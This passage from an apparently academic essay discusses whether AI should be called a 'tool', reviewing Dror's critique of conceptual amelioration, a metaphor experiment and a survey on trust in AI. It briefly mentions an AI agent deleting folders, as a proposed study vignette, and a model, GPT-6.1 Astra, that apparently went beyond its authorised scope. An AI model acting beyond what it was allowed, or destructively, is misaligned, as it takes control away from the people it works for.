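People can also agree that AI is a tool and disagree about what follows from that. *Control panels to clarify user intent with Large Language Models* (2026) recounts an exchange in which a researcher called AI "just a tool (or a supertool)". His correspondent, Shah, accepted this as a description of what AI is but thought it might understate the practical stakes. Shah replied that a hammer does not change what its users believe they know or obscure who is accountable.

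Löhr's approach also has a difficulty, which is that people revise inferences constantly. Someone who learns that dishwashers use less water than washing by hand has changed an inference about dishwashers, but nobody would call that a social disruption. His approach needs an account of which inferences matter. For "tool", inferences about choice, responsibility and interests are good candidates, because people act on them when they assign blame or throw something away.

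A better way to study how people classify AI may be to ask what they infer about it. Asking for a metaphor produces a label, and people who share a label may expect different things. Kahn and colleagues instead asked children whether the robot Robovie could be owned, sold, paid or shut in a closet. Researchers could similarly show adults an AI agent that deleted some folders and ask who chose to delete them, who should pay and whether it would be wrong to erase the agent.

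### How much would a new concept change?

Dror, in *What's Wrong With “Conceptual Amelioration”?*, doubts that a definition would achieve as much as philosophers hope, even if it spread and changed people's inferences. The paper criticises how philosophers practise conceptual amelioration, which is the attempt to make the world more just by improving people's concepts, as Haslanger proposes. Dror argues that philosophers often have no plausible account of how an improved concept would catch on in an unjust world, that their attention to meanings can distract them from working out what justice requires, and that they overstate how much social change depends on conceptual change.

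Most proposals about "tool" aim to keep the concept usable, with making society more just at most a secondary aim. The second complaint therefore applies less to them, except where a debate about whether AI is an agent replaces one about who should pay for its mistakes. The first complaint applies almost unchanged. Fagan, Dron, and Ning and Ding offer definitions or new terms, but a definition alone doesn't give companies, journalists and customers a reason to adopt it. Companies may even prefer to call AI an "agent" in advertisements and a "tool" when customers complain.

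The evidence on the third complaint is mixed. Psychologists have found that metaphors can affect what people recommend. In an experiment described in Times Higher Education's *Generative AI is not just a tool for learning*, people who read about crime as a beast suggested policing and punishment, while those who read about it as a plague were more likely to suggest social reform. Only 2% mentioned the metaphor when they explained their answers. The article argues that "tool" similarly suggests moral neutrality and a high degree of control. But the experiment was about crime, and it measured what people recommended just after reading a passage, which is very different from changing a policy.

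Cheng and colleagues could explain 12% of the variation in people's trust in AI from demographic differences, the date of the survey and how much people used AI. Adding the type of metaphor people used for AI raised this to 15%, and adding the scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence raised it to 21%. Whether someone said "tool" or "friend" added fairly little, and less than the attitude the metaphor expressed. Cheng and colleagues recommend thinking of AI as a tool, not as a genie or a god, to discourage misplaced trust. However, they acknowledge that their data can't show whether metaphors affect behaviour. People who already trust AI may choose warmer words.

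Dror's third complaint therefore seems right about large claims, such as that society will control AI better if everyone calls it a tool. Calling GPT-6.1 Astra a tool would not have kept it within its authorised scope. The complaint is weaker where a rule or a routine depends on the word, as in the dispute over the translator's contract.

Dror would keep conceptual amelioration, if at all, only to support ideology critique, which exposes ideas that help sustain unjust arrangements. Some of the work on "tool" could take that form. A critic can identify who configured an AI system and who had the power to stop it, and so show that a company is using "tool" or "agent" to shift blame, without redefining either word.
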